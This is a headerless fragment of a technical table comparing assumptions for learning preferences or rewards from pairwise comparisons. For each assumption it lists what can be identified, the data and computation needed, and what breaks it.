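| Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition | Choices close to a known model | Scale, if all best estimates give the same rewards | Easy search, but the condition is hard to verify | Redundant network weights |
| ρ-concavity | Heavy-tailed noise of known shape | Scale | Several answers can create false peaks | Occasional absurd answers |
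| One unknown rising link | One value per option and the same link for every pair | Direction | Near the usual rate for simple policies; objective not concave | Wrong link, including some that are not log-concave |
| Sign of the difference | The same, with a link that is steep enough at zero | A direction in which to improve the policy | Many comparisons of batches; grows with the number of weights | Wrong link and flat tails |
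| Strong stochastic transitivity | One order that holds against every opponent | Order and choice probabilities | Nearly the usual data; no known fast method at the best rate | Several criteria behind a choice |
| Median condition | The better option wins at least half the time | Direction for linear rewards, otherwise order | Eight times the data to halve the error; hard to compute | Uneven attention and random lapses |
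| Scores from choice probabilities | Nothing about values | The score that the analyst chose | Needs some comparisons of every pair; easy to compute | Cycles and disagreement |
| Log-concave noise of unknown shape | Equal, independent noise with bounded variance | Order, except for near-ties | V/ε² full rankings, or V/(P_min ε²) winners; easy to compute | Wrong noise distribution |
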